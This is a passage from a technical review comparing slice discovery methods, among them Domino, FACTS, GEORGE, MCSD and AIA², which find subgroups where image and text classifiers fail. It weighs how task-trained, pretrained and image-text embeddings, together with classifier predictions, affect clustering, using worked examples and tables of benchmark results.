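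Multiplying the terms assumes that embedding, label and prediction are independent within a cluster. If a cluster's errors all lie on one side of it, this assumption fails, and splitting the cluster into a mostly correct part and a mostly wrong part fits the data better. Errors therefore affect where the clusters divide. Using the label and prediction instead of the loss also separates different errors that can have the same loss, such as a blond person classified as non-blond and a non-blond person classified as blond.

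Eyuboglu and colleagues compress large embeddings to 128 dimensions, fit 25 clusters, and return the clusters where the model's predictions differ most from the true labels. They start the fit from the cells of the confusion matrix, which groups examples by true and predicted label, because starting from k-means clusters of the embeddings gave results that mixed correct and incorrect predictions.

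A small example shows what γ does. Suppose blond faces form two equally large clusters along a single embedding dimension, each with a variance of 1. Cluster A is centred on 0, and the classifier recognises 90% of its members as blond. Cluster B is centred on 3, and the classifier recognises only 20%. Another blond face lies at 1, closer to A, but the classifier calls it non-blond. Both clusters contain only blond faces, so the label term cancels, and the odds that the face belongs to A rather than B are

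$$e^{(2^2-1^2)/2}\times\left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^{\gamma}\approx 4.5\times 8^{-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, and the face belongs to A with a probability of 82%. That probability falls to 61% at γ = 0.5 and 36% at γ = 1. The face moves from the cluster of similar images to the cluster of similar errors at about γ = 0.72.

Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which in this example would put the odds at 240 million to one in favour of B. But real embeddings have many more dimensions, and small differences in fit add up across them. With 128 dimensions, cluster A could outweigh the prediction term if it fitted the image better by an average of 0.16 per dimension on the log scale. A suitable γ therefore depends on the size of the embedding, so a value tuned for one encoder may not suit another. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ if the clusters look incoherent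 and raise it if the classifier does well on them.

The Domino paper tested its mixture model separately from the choice of embedding by giving several slice discovery methods the same image-text embeddings. On natural images, for rare subclasses and groups with unreliable labels, Domino had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. But when a spurious correlation had caused the errors, a baseline that returned the cells of the confusion matrix did better than Domino. If a classifier relies heavily on a correlation, its errors may already identify the examples where the correlation fails. This result weakens the case for adding an external embedding on Waterbirds and CelebA, the field's two main benchmarks, because both involve spurious correlations.

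### FACTS: amplify the bias, then cluster

An ordinary network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, and its predictions then no longer reveal them. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a second classifier to be as biased as possible and combines its outputs with CLIP embeddings.

They make the classifier biased by training a ResNet-50 with a strong penalty on its weights, which limits it to simple rules such as "grass means bird". They balance the classes during training so that the network cannot do well by always predicting the largest one. They try penalties λ from 0.001 to 2, and for each one keep the version of the network with the highest training accuracy. They then choose the penalty that maximises

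$$\sigma(\lambda)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\operatorname{Var}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\big[p_\lambda(y\mid x)\big]$$

where C is the number of classes, $D_c$ the examples of class c, and $p_\lambda(y\mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

If 95% of a class fits the shortcut and gets a probability of 0.9, while the other 5% gets 0.1, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.8², or 0.030. If the penalty is too weak, the network memorises the exceptions and nearly every example gets a probability close to 1. If the penalty is too strong, a two-class network gives every example a probability of about one half. The variance is near zero in both cases, so the criterion favours a penalty in between.

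The criterion needs no group labels, but it can also respond to differences unrelated to the shortcut. If a network gave half of a class 0.9 and the other half 0.5 because the second half was poorly lit, the variance would be 0.040, higher than in the biased case. On the one dataset where Yenamandra and colleagues report checking the criterion, the penalty with the highest variance also revealed the exceptions best.

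The check used NICO++, a dataset of photographs of objects in different contexts. Yenamandra and colleagues grouped the objects into six classes, such as birds and mammals, and paired each class with one of six contexts, such as grass or rock. They built three versions in which, on average, 75%, 90% or 95% of the images with a given context belonged to its paired class. Each class has five rare groups, such as birds on water, for 30 in total.

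In the 95% version, an ordinary network's training accuracy was 0.1 percentage points higher on the common groups than on the rare ones, while the biased network's was 23 points higher. Yenamandra and colleagues ranked images by how little probability the network gave to the correct label, and amplifying the bias raised the average precision for finding rare-group images from 0.14 to 0.31. The next-best amplification method they tried reached 0.25.

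A ranking cannot tell birds on water from birds on rock, which is why the method also clusters. It fits a separate mixture of 36 clusters to each class:

$$\max\ \sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(b_i\mid S_j)^{\alpha}$$

Here $z_i$ is the CLIP embedding and $b_i$ is the vector of the biased network's raw scores for all the classes. Both are Gaussian within a cluster. There is no label term, because every example in a mixture has the same label. On the 95% version, Yenamandra and colleagues used α = 0.25. This weight isn't comparable to Domino's γ = 10, because six continuous scores can separate examples much more sharply than one predicted label. Finally, the method ranks the clusters by accuracy and shows an auditor the top images from the least accurate ones.

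The table gives precision-at-10 on test images. Failure Directions, one of the two baselines, trains a classifier for each class to predict where the original model will make mistakes.

| Dataset | FACTS | Domino | Failure Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| NICO++ 75% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| NICO++ 90% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| NICO++ 95% | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

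Waterbirds and CelebA are too easy to show a clear difference between FACTS and Domino, because each class has at most one rare group. On NICO++, FACTS leads by 32 to 35 points. Failure Directions is unlikely to do well there because it finds only one kind of failure per class.

Some of the 0.62 score on NICO++ may be luck. Each rare group makes up a sixth of its class in the test set, and the measure uses whichever cluster matches the group best. With 36 random orderings of a class, the best would average a precision-at-10 of about 0.44. Real clusters are probably less varied than random orderings, so the score expected by chance should be lower than 0.44, but it is still above zero, which makes 0.62 less impressive.

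Recall was also limited. Yenamandra and colleagues cut off each best-matching cluster at the size of the true group, and the cluster then contained 34% of the group on average, compared with 15% for Domino. An auditor could use such clusters, but someone using them as group labels for retraining would miss about two thirds of the group on average. The researchers did not test retraining.

Their ablations on the 95% version show which signals matter.

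| What the mixture clusters | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted label | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.38 |
| CLIP and predicted label | 0.38 |
| Biased network's scores | 0.58 |
| CLIP and ordinary network's scores | 0.36 |
| CLIP and biased network's scores | 0.62 |

The full combination did best, but the biased network's scores alone came within four points of it. When scores from an ordinary network replaced the biased ones, the combination was no better than CLIP alone. These results support using a biased task model much more strongly than adding CLIP to it.

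FACTS also assumes that no image has more than one spurious attribute. A photograph of a bird on grass at dusk would violate this assumption. If both the grass and the dusk affected the classifier, the biased network might amplify only the easier attribute.

### Medical images without class labels

Domino's label term and FACTS's separate mixtures require class labels. The label-free version of Domino in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* uses only the CLIP embedding and the classifier's predicted probabilities. It fits 15 clusters to validation images, then assigns new images to them.

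The first test used chest X-rays with two artificial marks, a hospital tag in one corner and a set of bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared with probability p on images of patients with the disease and with probability 1 − p on the others, where p ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. In the test images, each mark was equally common in both classes. The accuracies on the purest clusters matched those on the four true groups. The accuracy gap between these clusters was larger than the gap an auditor who knew only about the lines would have found.

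Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. At p = 0.8, the method found separate clusters for all four combinations of the marks. However, both marks were conspicuous and strongly linked to the label, so this shows that the method works in an easy case.

Bissoto and colleagues ran their main test on 223,228 real chest X-rays, using a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray. They conclude that the clusters expose gaps that conventional analysis misses.

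But the range is wider partly because the clustering used predictions. In the worst cluster, the classifier had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, so it called almost every image positive. The classifier's overall sensitivity of 47%, specificity of 94% and accuracy of 87% imply that only about 58% of its positive predictions were correct. A random sample of positive predictions would therefore have been about as accurate as this cluster. Bissoto and colleagues found nothing that the cluster's members shared except high scores. The cluster is a reason to be cautious about positive predictions, but it is not evidence of a hidden group of patients.

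The same thing probably happened in the earlier paper's test on skin lesions, where the classifier had an accuracy of 5% on the worst cluster, which contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. The classifier must therefore have called nearly all of the benign lesions malignant. Without the label term, the mixture can separate correct positive predictions from incorrect ones only through the embedding.

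The second-worst cardiomegaly cluster, on which the classifier was 76% accurate, was more informative. Bissoto and colleagues saw pacemakers in many of its images. They retrained the classifier with GroupDRO, using membership of this cluster as the group label. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on the 200 test images with pacemaker annotations. With so few images, the standard error of each figure is at least three points, so the gain could be due to chance.

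Bissoto and colleagues also replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text. The range of accuracies hardly changed, and the worst cluster again had an accuracy of 61% and consisted almost entirely of positive predictions. One would expect this if the predictions, rather than the embedding, define that cluster.

Both encoders produced a cluster with many pacemakers, but the embedding affected what the other clusters had in common. Four of the 15 BiomedCLIP clusters were associated with lung conditions, compared with none of the CLIP clusters. BiomedCLIP also produced a cluster of older patients, but only the CLIP clusters showed a link with body mass index. An auditor who compared only the accuracy gaps would conclude that the choice of encoder was unimportant, even though it changed which patients the clusters described.

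### Combining sentence embeddings with predictions

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, apply the same idea to text, and use the clusters for training instead of auditing. For each training sentence, they join an embedding from a general-purpose encoder to the task model's vector of predictions:

$$u_i=[\,\bar z_i\ \Vert\ \alpha\,\bar p_i\,]$$

Both vectors have length one before α scales the predictions. Rao and colleagues connect each sentence to its 15 nearest neighbours in this space, then divide the network into densely connected communities, which serve as clusters. They look for labels that are rarer in a cluster than in the whole dataset. From the sentences with those labels, they take the ones that are hardest for the model, have a large language model write variations of them, and add these to the training data. They repeat the process over eight rounds of training, so the clusters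 change as the model learns.

They tested the method on disaster tweets (HumAID), company reviews (WWW2015) and a name-finding task with text from five fields (CrossNER). The true groups are the disasters, companies and fields. The table shows the worst group's accuracy for the first two datasets and its F1 for the third.

| How the clusters are formed | HumAID | WWW2015 | CrossNER |
|---|---|---|---|
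| Embeddings and predictions, α = 0.1 | 71.8 | 80.9 | 63.8 |
| Embeddings only | 70.0 | 77.7 | 62.5 |
| Predictions only | 65.5 | 76.6 | 61.8 |
| Random division | 70.8 | 80.0 | 61.1 |

The combination beats both single signals on all three datasets, as the thesis predicts, but the results for random clusters make this less convincing. On HumAID and WWW2015, random clusters did better than clusters from either signal alone and scored within a point of the combination. A one-point difference is weak evidence because the full method's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.2 points. Much of the benefit on these two datasets seems to come from the added training sentences, whichever clusters they are based on. The clusters mattered more on CrossNER, where the combination scored 2.7 points higher than random clusters.

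Clusters that matched the true groups more closely did not reliably bring a larger improvement. Rao and colleagues measured this match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their clusters scored 0.64 on HumAID and 0.62 on WWW2015, but only 0.27 on RE3D, a small collection of security documents. Yet on RE3D the clusters beat a random division by 1.8 points on the worst group, about twice the margin on HumAID or WWW2015.

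Rao and colleagues warn that the clusters become less reliable when the embeddings or predictions are noisy or a poor match for the subject. The predictions are likely to be the weaker of the two early in training, which is one reason to train the model for a round before clustering.

### How much weight to give each signal

The weight γ determines which similarity counts when two images look alike but the classifier treats them differently, or when they look different but produce the same error. In experiments on X-rays and skin lesions, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* increased γ step by step. At first the accuracy gap between clusters widened while their purity, the extent to which members shared a known attribute, stayed about the same. Then purity fell sharply. The paper chose the last value before this drop, which was γ = 10 for X-rays and γ = 50 for skin lesions.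 Tuning γ this way requires annotated attributes to measure purity, even though the clustering itself needs no labels.

Within one dataset, results seem fairly insensitive to the exact weight, α. On HumAID, Rao and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy between 71.0% and 72.1% for every α from 0.05 to 0.5, but 68.5% at α = 1. The best values are surprisingly small. Predicted probabilities are never negative, so at α = 0.1 they can add at most 0.02 to the squared distance between two tweets, whereas embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.7 contribute 0.6. The predictions therefore mostly affect the ranking of neighbours that are about equally close in meaning.

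The choice of task model that supplies the scores can matter more than the weight those scores get. When Yenamandra and colleagues varied the weight and other settings of their mixture on the 95% version of NICO++, precision-at-10 stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. It fell to 0.36 when they replaced the biased network's scores with an ordinary network's.

Other methods avoid putting the two signals in a single mixture. *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms the clusters first, then ranks them by how consistent their errors are and how close together their members lie. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for groups with both high loss and high coherence, which it measures without group labels. LADDER, the caption-retrieval method of Ghosh and colleagues, goes further in joining the two models. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER maps the classifier's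 features into an image-text space, where it can compare correctly and incorrectly classified images with sentences. Its descriptions are therefore based on what the classifier represents, whereas Domino's depend on what CLIP represents.

Using errors to form clusters can also exaggerate how badly the classifier does on the attribute that a cluster's members share. Suppose 100 blond people wear hats and the classifier gets 90 of them right. A high weight on errors could put the ten mistakes in a separate cluster, where accuracy is zero and every image shows a hat. An auditor would reasonably conclude that the classifier fails on hats, although it is 90% accurate on them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites evidence from Johnson and colleagues that models often fail on a discovered cluster but not on the full set of examples of the concept it suggests. It therefore treats each cluster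 as a hypothesis and tests it by collecting every example that fits the description, including those the model got right.

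## What happens when only the embedding is changed

Most of the results so far come from pipelines that differ in several parts at once, but two studies come closer to isolating the effect of the embedding. Sohoni and colleagues replaced the task-trained features in GEORGE with BiT embeddings, and Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino on several embeddings in turn. Their results seem to conflict, since task-trained features did better on three of GEORGE's four datasets but clearly worse in Domino's tests on natural images. Other changes made along with the embedding explain some of this conflict.

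### BiT embeddings in GEORGE

Sohoni and colleagues computed BiT embeddings with a ResNet-50, clustered them within each class, and trained the final network with GroupDRO using the same settings as before. The table shows the results on CelebA. Precision and recall are for the cluster that best matches blond men.

| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy | Precision | Recall |
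|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 40.3% | 95.7% | – | – |
| Clusters of task-trained features | 53.7% | 94.6% | 14% | 88% |
| Clusters of BiT embeddings | 87.3% | 91.5% | 93% | 68% |
| True groups | 89.3% | 92.8% | – | – |

BiT embeddings close nearly all of the gap to the true groups. Of the 24,267 blond faces in the training set, 1,387 are men. At these levels of precision and recall, the task-trained cluster contains about 1,220 men and 7,500 women, while the BiT cluster contains about 940 men and 70 women.

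Although the BiT cluster misses a third of the blond men, it still leads to a much better classifier. GroupDRO can tolerate some impurity in a cluster, but if the cluster is mostly women, they get most of the extra weight. High recall is therefore not enough for retraining when precision is as low as 14%.

The BiT clusters also gave a closer estimate of the original classifier's worst-group accuracy. The classifier's accuracy on the worst BiT cluster was 33.9%, 6 points below the true figure, while its accuracy on the worst task-trained cluster was 16 points above it. Among non-blond faces, where men and women are almost equally common, the BiT clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy.

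On Waterbirds, U-MNIST and ISIC, BiT did worse than the task-trained features. Sohoni and colleagues give no accuracies for these runs, but they report that the BiT clusters had lower precision and recall for the badly served groups. On U-MNIST, BiT never put the 8s in a cluster of their own. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that these tasks need task-specific information that BiT's features lack.

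### One dimension against 2,048

The comparison changed more than the embedding. On CelebA, the two sides differed as follows.

| | Task-trained side | BiT side |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 fine-tuned on hair colour with a strong weight penalty | ResNet-50 pretrained on broad data |
| Dimensions clustered | 1 (the loss component) | 2,048 |
| Algorithm | Gaussian mixture | k-means |
| Extra step to find small clusters | No | Yes |

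The loss component keeps only the part of an embedding that affects the classifier's score, so it cannot distinguish two faces that get the same score for different reasons. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding measures how blond the hair looks, the second is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the classifier adds the two. A man with very blond hair at (2, −1) and a woman with light brown hair at (0, 1) both score 1. They have the same loss component even though they are 2.8 units apart in the full embedding.

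On CelebA this matters because most of the classifier's mistakes on blond faces involve women. Yu and colleagues trained a similar ResNet-50 and measured 76.4% accuracy over all blond faces. If men make up 6% of those faces and the classifier gets 40% of them right, they account for 3.6 of the 23.6 mistakes per 100 blond faces, or about 15%. A cluster of faces with low scores should therefore have a precision of around 15% for blond men, and GEORGE's cluster had 14%. Sorting faces by error would be expected to give about the same result, whatever else the embedding contains.

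This probably explains why other researchers found gender in the features of CelebA classifiers while GEORGE mostly did not. Seo and colleagues clustered the full embedding and came within 5 points of BiT's worst-group accuracy, and Le and colleagues did much better with clusters of ERM features than with groups based on errors. Both pipelines used the groups differently from GEORGE, so the 5-point difference doesn't isolate BiT's advantage either.

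The purity scores for ERM features don't fill this gap, because they could be high even if no cluster isolated the blond men. The missing test is GEORGE with k-means on all 2,048 task-trained dimensions, including the extra step for small clusters.

The same difference in dimensions makes the task-trained features' advantage over BiT harder to interpret on Waterbirds. Sohoni and colleagues found that the loss component led to much better worst-group accuracy on this dataset than a UMAP projection of the same network's features. Reducing the embedding to one dimension therefore helped, and the full task-trained embedding might not have beaten BiT. The result shows that a failing classifier's scores can be more useful than a general embedding, but it provides little evidence about the geometry of the classifier's features.

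The comparisons on U-MNIST and ISIC are fairer because GEORGE clustered a two-dimensional projection of the whole task-trained embedding. The algorithms still differed, but the loss component cannot explain the task-trained features' advantage on these datasets.

### Domino's comparison of embeddings

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a much larger test. They took existing datasets, altered them so that classifiers would fail on a chosen slice, trained a separate classifier on each altered version, and checked whether Domino could find the slice. They used three kinds of slice:

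- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up between 1% and 10% of its class.
- A correlation slice contains the examples that break a correlation between the label and another attribute, with a correlation coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8.
- A noisy-label slice is a subclass in which between 1% and 30% of the labels are wrong.

The evaluation included only settings where the classifier's accuracy on the slice was at least ten points lower than elsewhere. This left 1,235 settings with trained classifiers.

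| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 |
| EEG (recordings of brain activity) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On natural images, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points in mean precision-at-10. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, as we would expect from the argument for task-trained features.

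More than half of the natural-image settings involve correlations, so the average gap is smaller than the gap on the other settings. For example, if every setting counts equally and the gap on correlation slices were 5 points, the gap on rare and noisy-label slices would have to be about 26 points for the overall gap to be 15.

The 15-point gap may not reflect a general advantage of pretrained embeddings over task-trained ones, for three reasons. First, the classifier was a ResNet-18 that started from random weights and trained for at most ten epochs, whereas the task-trained networks in GEORGE's CelebA and Waterbirds experiments started from ImageNet weights. Part of the gap may therefore come from pretraining, which would also benefit a fine-tuned classifier.

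BiT also had an unusual advantage on some slices. In the public release of this benchmark, as Yu and colleagues describe it, the rare and noisy-label slices come from ImageNet and the correlation slices from CelebA. The public versions of BiT learned to predict ImageNet categories, so their training data probably included labels for the subclasses that Domino was meant to discover. But CLIP did not train on those labels in the same way and performed just as well, so this advantage cannot explain the whole gap.

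The third reason is that Domino's mixture model uses the classifier's predicted label alongside every embedding. The prediction adds information about the classifier that CLIP embeddings lack, but it adds little to the classifier's own activations, which already determine it. External embeddings therefore get some help from the task model even when the slicing method is held fixed. The experiment is better evidence for auditing with an external embedding and the classifier's predictions together than for clustering the external embedding alone.

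Even with these advantages, Domino identified only 36% of the true slices across all settings, compared with about 24% for the best earlier method.

### Simulated classifiers, X-rays and EEG

A real classifier may also fail on a coherent group that nobody labelled. If Domino finds that group instead of the planted one, its score drops even though the discovery is useful. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues repeated the tests with simulated classifiers, whose random predictions depend only on the true label and whether the example belongs to the slice. For natural images, they set sensitivity and specificity to 40% inside the slice and 75% outside. The errors outside the slice follow no pattern, so there should be no other failing group.

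A simulated classifier has no network, so it has no activations to cluster. Activations from a different classifier would not be a fair substitute, because they did not cause the simulated errors. Tests with simulated classifiers can therefore compare external embeddings with one another, but they cannot test whether a classifier's own features reveal the shortcut behind its mistakes.

The table gives mean precision-at-10 with simulated classifiers. The image-text encoders for X-rays and EEG learned from medical recordings paired with clinicians' reports.

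| Data | Encoder trained with text | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.570 (CLIP) | About 0.48 (BiT) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.765 (ConVIRT) | 0.695 (BiT) |
| EEG | 0.697 (EEG-CLIP) | 0.532 (seizure classifier) |

On natural images, Domino scored about 0.34 using embeddings from a ResNet-50 with random weights. It can evidently get a substantial score from the errors and whatever crude visual differences an untrained network preserves. It scored 0.23 higher with CLIP embeddings and 0.14 higher with BiT embeddings.

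CLIP led BiT by 9 points with simulated classifiers, but the two tied with real ones. Simulated classifiers may make the difference easier to see, because their errors are larger and more concentrated in the planted slice. But auditors work with real classifiers, so the tie is more relevant to them.

ConVIRT's lead on X-rays comes partly from having trained on similar data. It trained on X-rays and reports from 70% of the patients in the dataset used for the test, although Eyuboglu and colleagues excluded the test patients from its training. BiT trained on ordinary photographs. The 7-point difference therefore reflects training on both reports and X-rays, and it doesn't show how much the text helps by itself.

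The comparison on EEG recordings is the only one in the table that uses features from a network trained for the medical task. It is also the least precise, with 30 settings and 95% confidence intervals that barely overlap (0.605 to 0.784 and 0.459 to 0.608). The encoder that did better was trained on 6,254 recordings with neurologists' reports, and a tenth of its training loss came from classifying seizures, so it wasn't entirely independent of the task. The encoder trained with text also did better when the classifiers being audited were real.

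### Rare groups and broken correlations

The results suggest that the best embedding for finding a classifier's failure depends on what caused the failure. A classifier that uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs has to represent the drains, so its activations can help separate patients with and without them. If a classifier fails on a rare kind of fracture because it saw too few examples, nothing in its training required it to distinguish that fracture from others. An encoder that learned from many more images or reports is more likely to have a direction for that fracture in its embedding space.

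Mislabelled subclasses are more like rare ones. Suppose annotators often mislabel hot dogs in a sandwich-recognition task. The labels give the classifier a confusing signal about hot dogs, but don't train it to learn a clear "hot dog" feature. An external encoder can still place the hot dogs together because it wasn't trained on those labels.

The natural-image experiment alone cannot establish this, because in the public release all the correlation slices involve faces and all the others involve ImageNet objects. In the X-ray experiment, all three kinds of slice come from one dataset, and the classifier's activations again did worst on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive with the image-text encoders on correlation slices. This is good support for the distinction, although only 45 of the 221 X-ray settings involved rare or noisy-label slices.

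The scores for different kinds of slice are less consistent. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that rare slices were generally the hardest to discover with every embedding. When Yu and colleagues ran Domino on 886 public settings with CLIP embeddings, its precision-at-10 was 52.5% on rare slices and 36.2% on correlation slices. They evaluated only the worst slice in each setting, which may account for some of the difference. CLIP's low score on correlation slices does not show that a task-trained embedding would have done better, because that would require comparing the embeddings on the same slices.

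GEORGE's results fit the distinction only in part.

| Dataset | Why the group is hard | Better embedding in GEORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | It breaks a correlation with the background | Task-trained |
| ISIC | It lacks the patch that makes other images easy | Task-trained |
| U-MNIST | It is rare | Task-trained |
| CelebA | It breaks a correlation with gender | BiT |

CelebA looks like the clearest exception, but the task-trained side was at a disadvantage because it used only one dimension. The correlation between blond hair and gender in CelebA is also fairly weak. Its coefficient is 0.31, compared with 0.87 for bird type and background in the Waterbirds training set, according to the group counts in *CB-SLICE*. Only 2% of the men are blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair. But three quarters of the women are not blond either, so the classifier still has to use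 hair to classify women. Blond men also make up under 1% of the training images, so they are a rare group as well as an exception to the correlation.

U-MNIST is an exception in the other direction. The 8s are rare, but clustering the task-trained features found them because the task requires the network to recognise individual digits. BiT was trained on photographs, where the differences between handwritten digits matter much less.

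A more accurate distinction is therefore whether representing the hidden attribute helps the classifier learn the task. It does when the attribute has a strong spurious correlation with the label, or when the task cannot be solved without recognising the subgroups. Otherwise, the classifier may have learned nothing useful about the attribute, and an external embedding is the better candidate. This fits the results above, but no experiment has varied the strength of the correlation while comparing full task-trained and external embeddings.

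### Swapping one pretrained encoder for another

Yu and colleagues tested whether their slice discovery method, MCSD, depends on the encoder. MCSD connects each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then gives every image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 by solving

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i w_i\le \alpha n$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the classifier's loss on image i, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first term favours images with high losses, and the second favours images that are each other's neighbours. The constraint limits the slice to a share α of the n images. "Manifold compactness" is the number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, averaged over the images in the slice, so its maximum is 10.

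They ran MCSD on the blond and non-blond faces of CelebA separately, with three encoders. The table also includes Domino with the first encoder.

| Encoder | Method | Accuracy, blond slice | Accuracy, non-blond slice | Compactness, blond slice | Compactness, non-blond slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | MCSD | 33.8% | 75.7% | 8.09 | 5.54 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | MCSD | 29.3% | 71.7% | 8.77 | 5.38 |
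| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | MCSD | 32.8% | 67.0% | 7.22 | 4.75 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Domino | 34.6% | 82.1% | 6.07 | 3.58 |
| – | All faces in the class | 76.4% | 98.2% | – | – |

With every encoder, MCSD found a slice on which the classifier did much worse than usual. The differences in accuracy on the blond slice are too small to rank the encoders. Each slice covered 5% of the blond test faces, or roughly 140 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about four points.

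The compactness scores don't provide a reliable ranking either, because they depend on an embedding. Scoring each slice in the space of the encoder that found it would mean comparing different neighbour graphs, while scoring them all in CLIP's space would favour CLIP. MCSD's lead over Domino on this measure is unsurprising, since MCSD maximises compactness as part of its objective.

The slices that MCSD found with CLIP ViT-B/32 still look convincing. A random sample from its blond slice contained only men, while a sample from Domino's blond slice also included women. MCSD's non-blond slice consisted of women in a vintage style, which is not one of CelebA's usual four groups. But these results come from one encoder, and the experiment did not include the classifier's own features or a self-supervised encoder.

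Luo and colleagues also changed the encoder while keeping the clustering fixed. Their method, SAGE, clusters each class with affinity propagation, an algorithm that picks representative examples and assigns the others to them. With CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings, the clusters had a purity above 90% for the spurious attribute on Waterbirds and CelebA. Luo and colleagues measured purity with other encoders but left the effect on worst-group accuracy to future work.

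A purity of 90% means different things on these two datasets. In the Waterbirds training set, clusters that contained no information about the background would score 95%, because 95% of each kind of bird has its usual background. Luo and colleagues included the more balanced validation images in this analysis, which lowers that baseline somewhat. On CelebA the baseline is only 58%, so purity above 90% shows that the clusters separate men from women. But it barely reflects how well they identify blond men, because getting every one of them wrong would lower purity by less than one percentage point.

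The clusters were less pure on MetaShift, matching the indoor and outdoor settings less closely, but SAGE still had the best worst-group accuracy of the methods Luo and colleagues compared there. Ranking encoders by purity alone could therefore mislead anyone who plans to retrain a model.

### Why method comparisons do not settle the question

Recent papers often compare Domino with GEORGE, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of using CLIP rather than task-trained features. *CB-SLICE*, for example, evaluates slice discovery on ordinary networks and on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as the size of a bird or the colour of its bill, and then predict the class from those concepts. The table gives precision-at-10. Its bottleneck models learned the concepts first and the classes second.

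| Dataset | Domino, ordinary network | GEORGE, ordinary network | Domino, bottleneck | GEORGE, bottleneck | CB-SLICE, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

The MNIST-Sum task is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. The CelebA task here is to predict a person's sex, and the difficult groups are blond men and women in heavy makeup, so its scores are not comparable with those for predicting hair colour.

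Domino scored higher than GEORGE on all four ordinary networks, but the differences on CelebA and MNIST-Sum were not statistically significant. GEORGE scored higher on MetaShift when the classifier was a bottleneck model. More importantly, the two methods differ in nearly every part. Domino combines CLIP embeddings with the true and predicted labels, while GEORGE clusters a two-dimensional projection of the classifier's features within each class. We cannot tell from the table which of these differences caused a gap in scores.

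CB-SLICE usually had the highest score, but it also used much more information. It requires concept labels for training, which included the type of background on Waterbirds, and blond hair and heavy makeup on CelebA. The attributes that define the difficult groups were therefore labelled, even though the groups themselves were not. The method also clusters only the examples that the model gets wrong, which excludes most of the majority from clustering. Its results support using concept labels when they are available, but they don't support any particular embedding for groups whose attributes are unlabelled.

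Domino's scores can change a lot with the rest of the experimental setup. In the FACTS experiments, its precision-at-10 on Waterbirds was 1.0, compared with 0.53 here for an ordinary network. *CB-SLICE* describes a validation set resampled to match the skewed training data, with only 44 waterbirds on land. It also chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which gave Domino four clusters instead of its usual 25. Either choice could make a rare group harder to find.

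Changing only the type of classifier also had a large effect. When a DenseNet-121 replaced the ResNet-18 in the Waterbirds experiment, Domino's precision-at-10 fell from 0.53 to 0.42 for the ordinary network and from 0.72 to 0.51 for the bottleneck model. Domino's CLIP embeddings did not depend on the classifier, so the drops must come from the different predictions. The drops of 11 and 21 points are similar in size to the 15-point gap between embeddings in the original Domino tests.

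### Comparing all three families

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare task-trained, self-supervised and image-text embeddings side by side for finding hidden groups. The closest recent work compares only self-supervised and image-text encoders.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) searched a large image collection for pairs with a similarity above 0.8 in either the CLIP or the DINO embedding and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP tended to place images together if they showed the same type of object or contained similar text, even when their style or context differed. DINO gave more weight to visual similarity.

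This suggests that DINO might separate two photographs of the same bird on different backgrounds more strongly than CLIP does. However, pairs chosen for extreme disagreement are weak evidence of typical distances, and k-means depends on all the distances within a class. CLIP can also respond strongly to context, as its zero-shot errors on Waterbirds show.

*Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) looks for clusters that one embedding separates better than another. In DINOv2's embedding, the members of some clusters of cat photographs were clearly closer to the cluster's average than randomly chosen cats were. In CLIP's embedding, some of the random cats were closer than members of the cluster. The same happened with photographs of human faces. Because the search looked for clusters that DINOv2 separated better, these examples show that the two encoders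 organise similar images differently, but not that DINOv2 is better overall.

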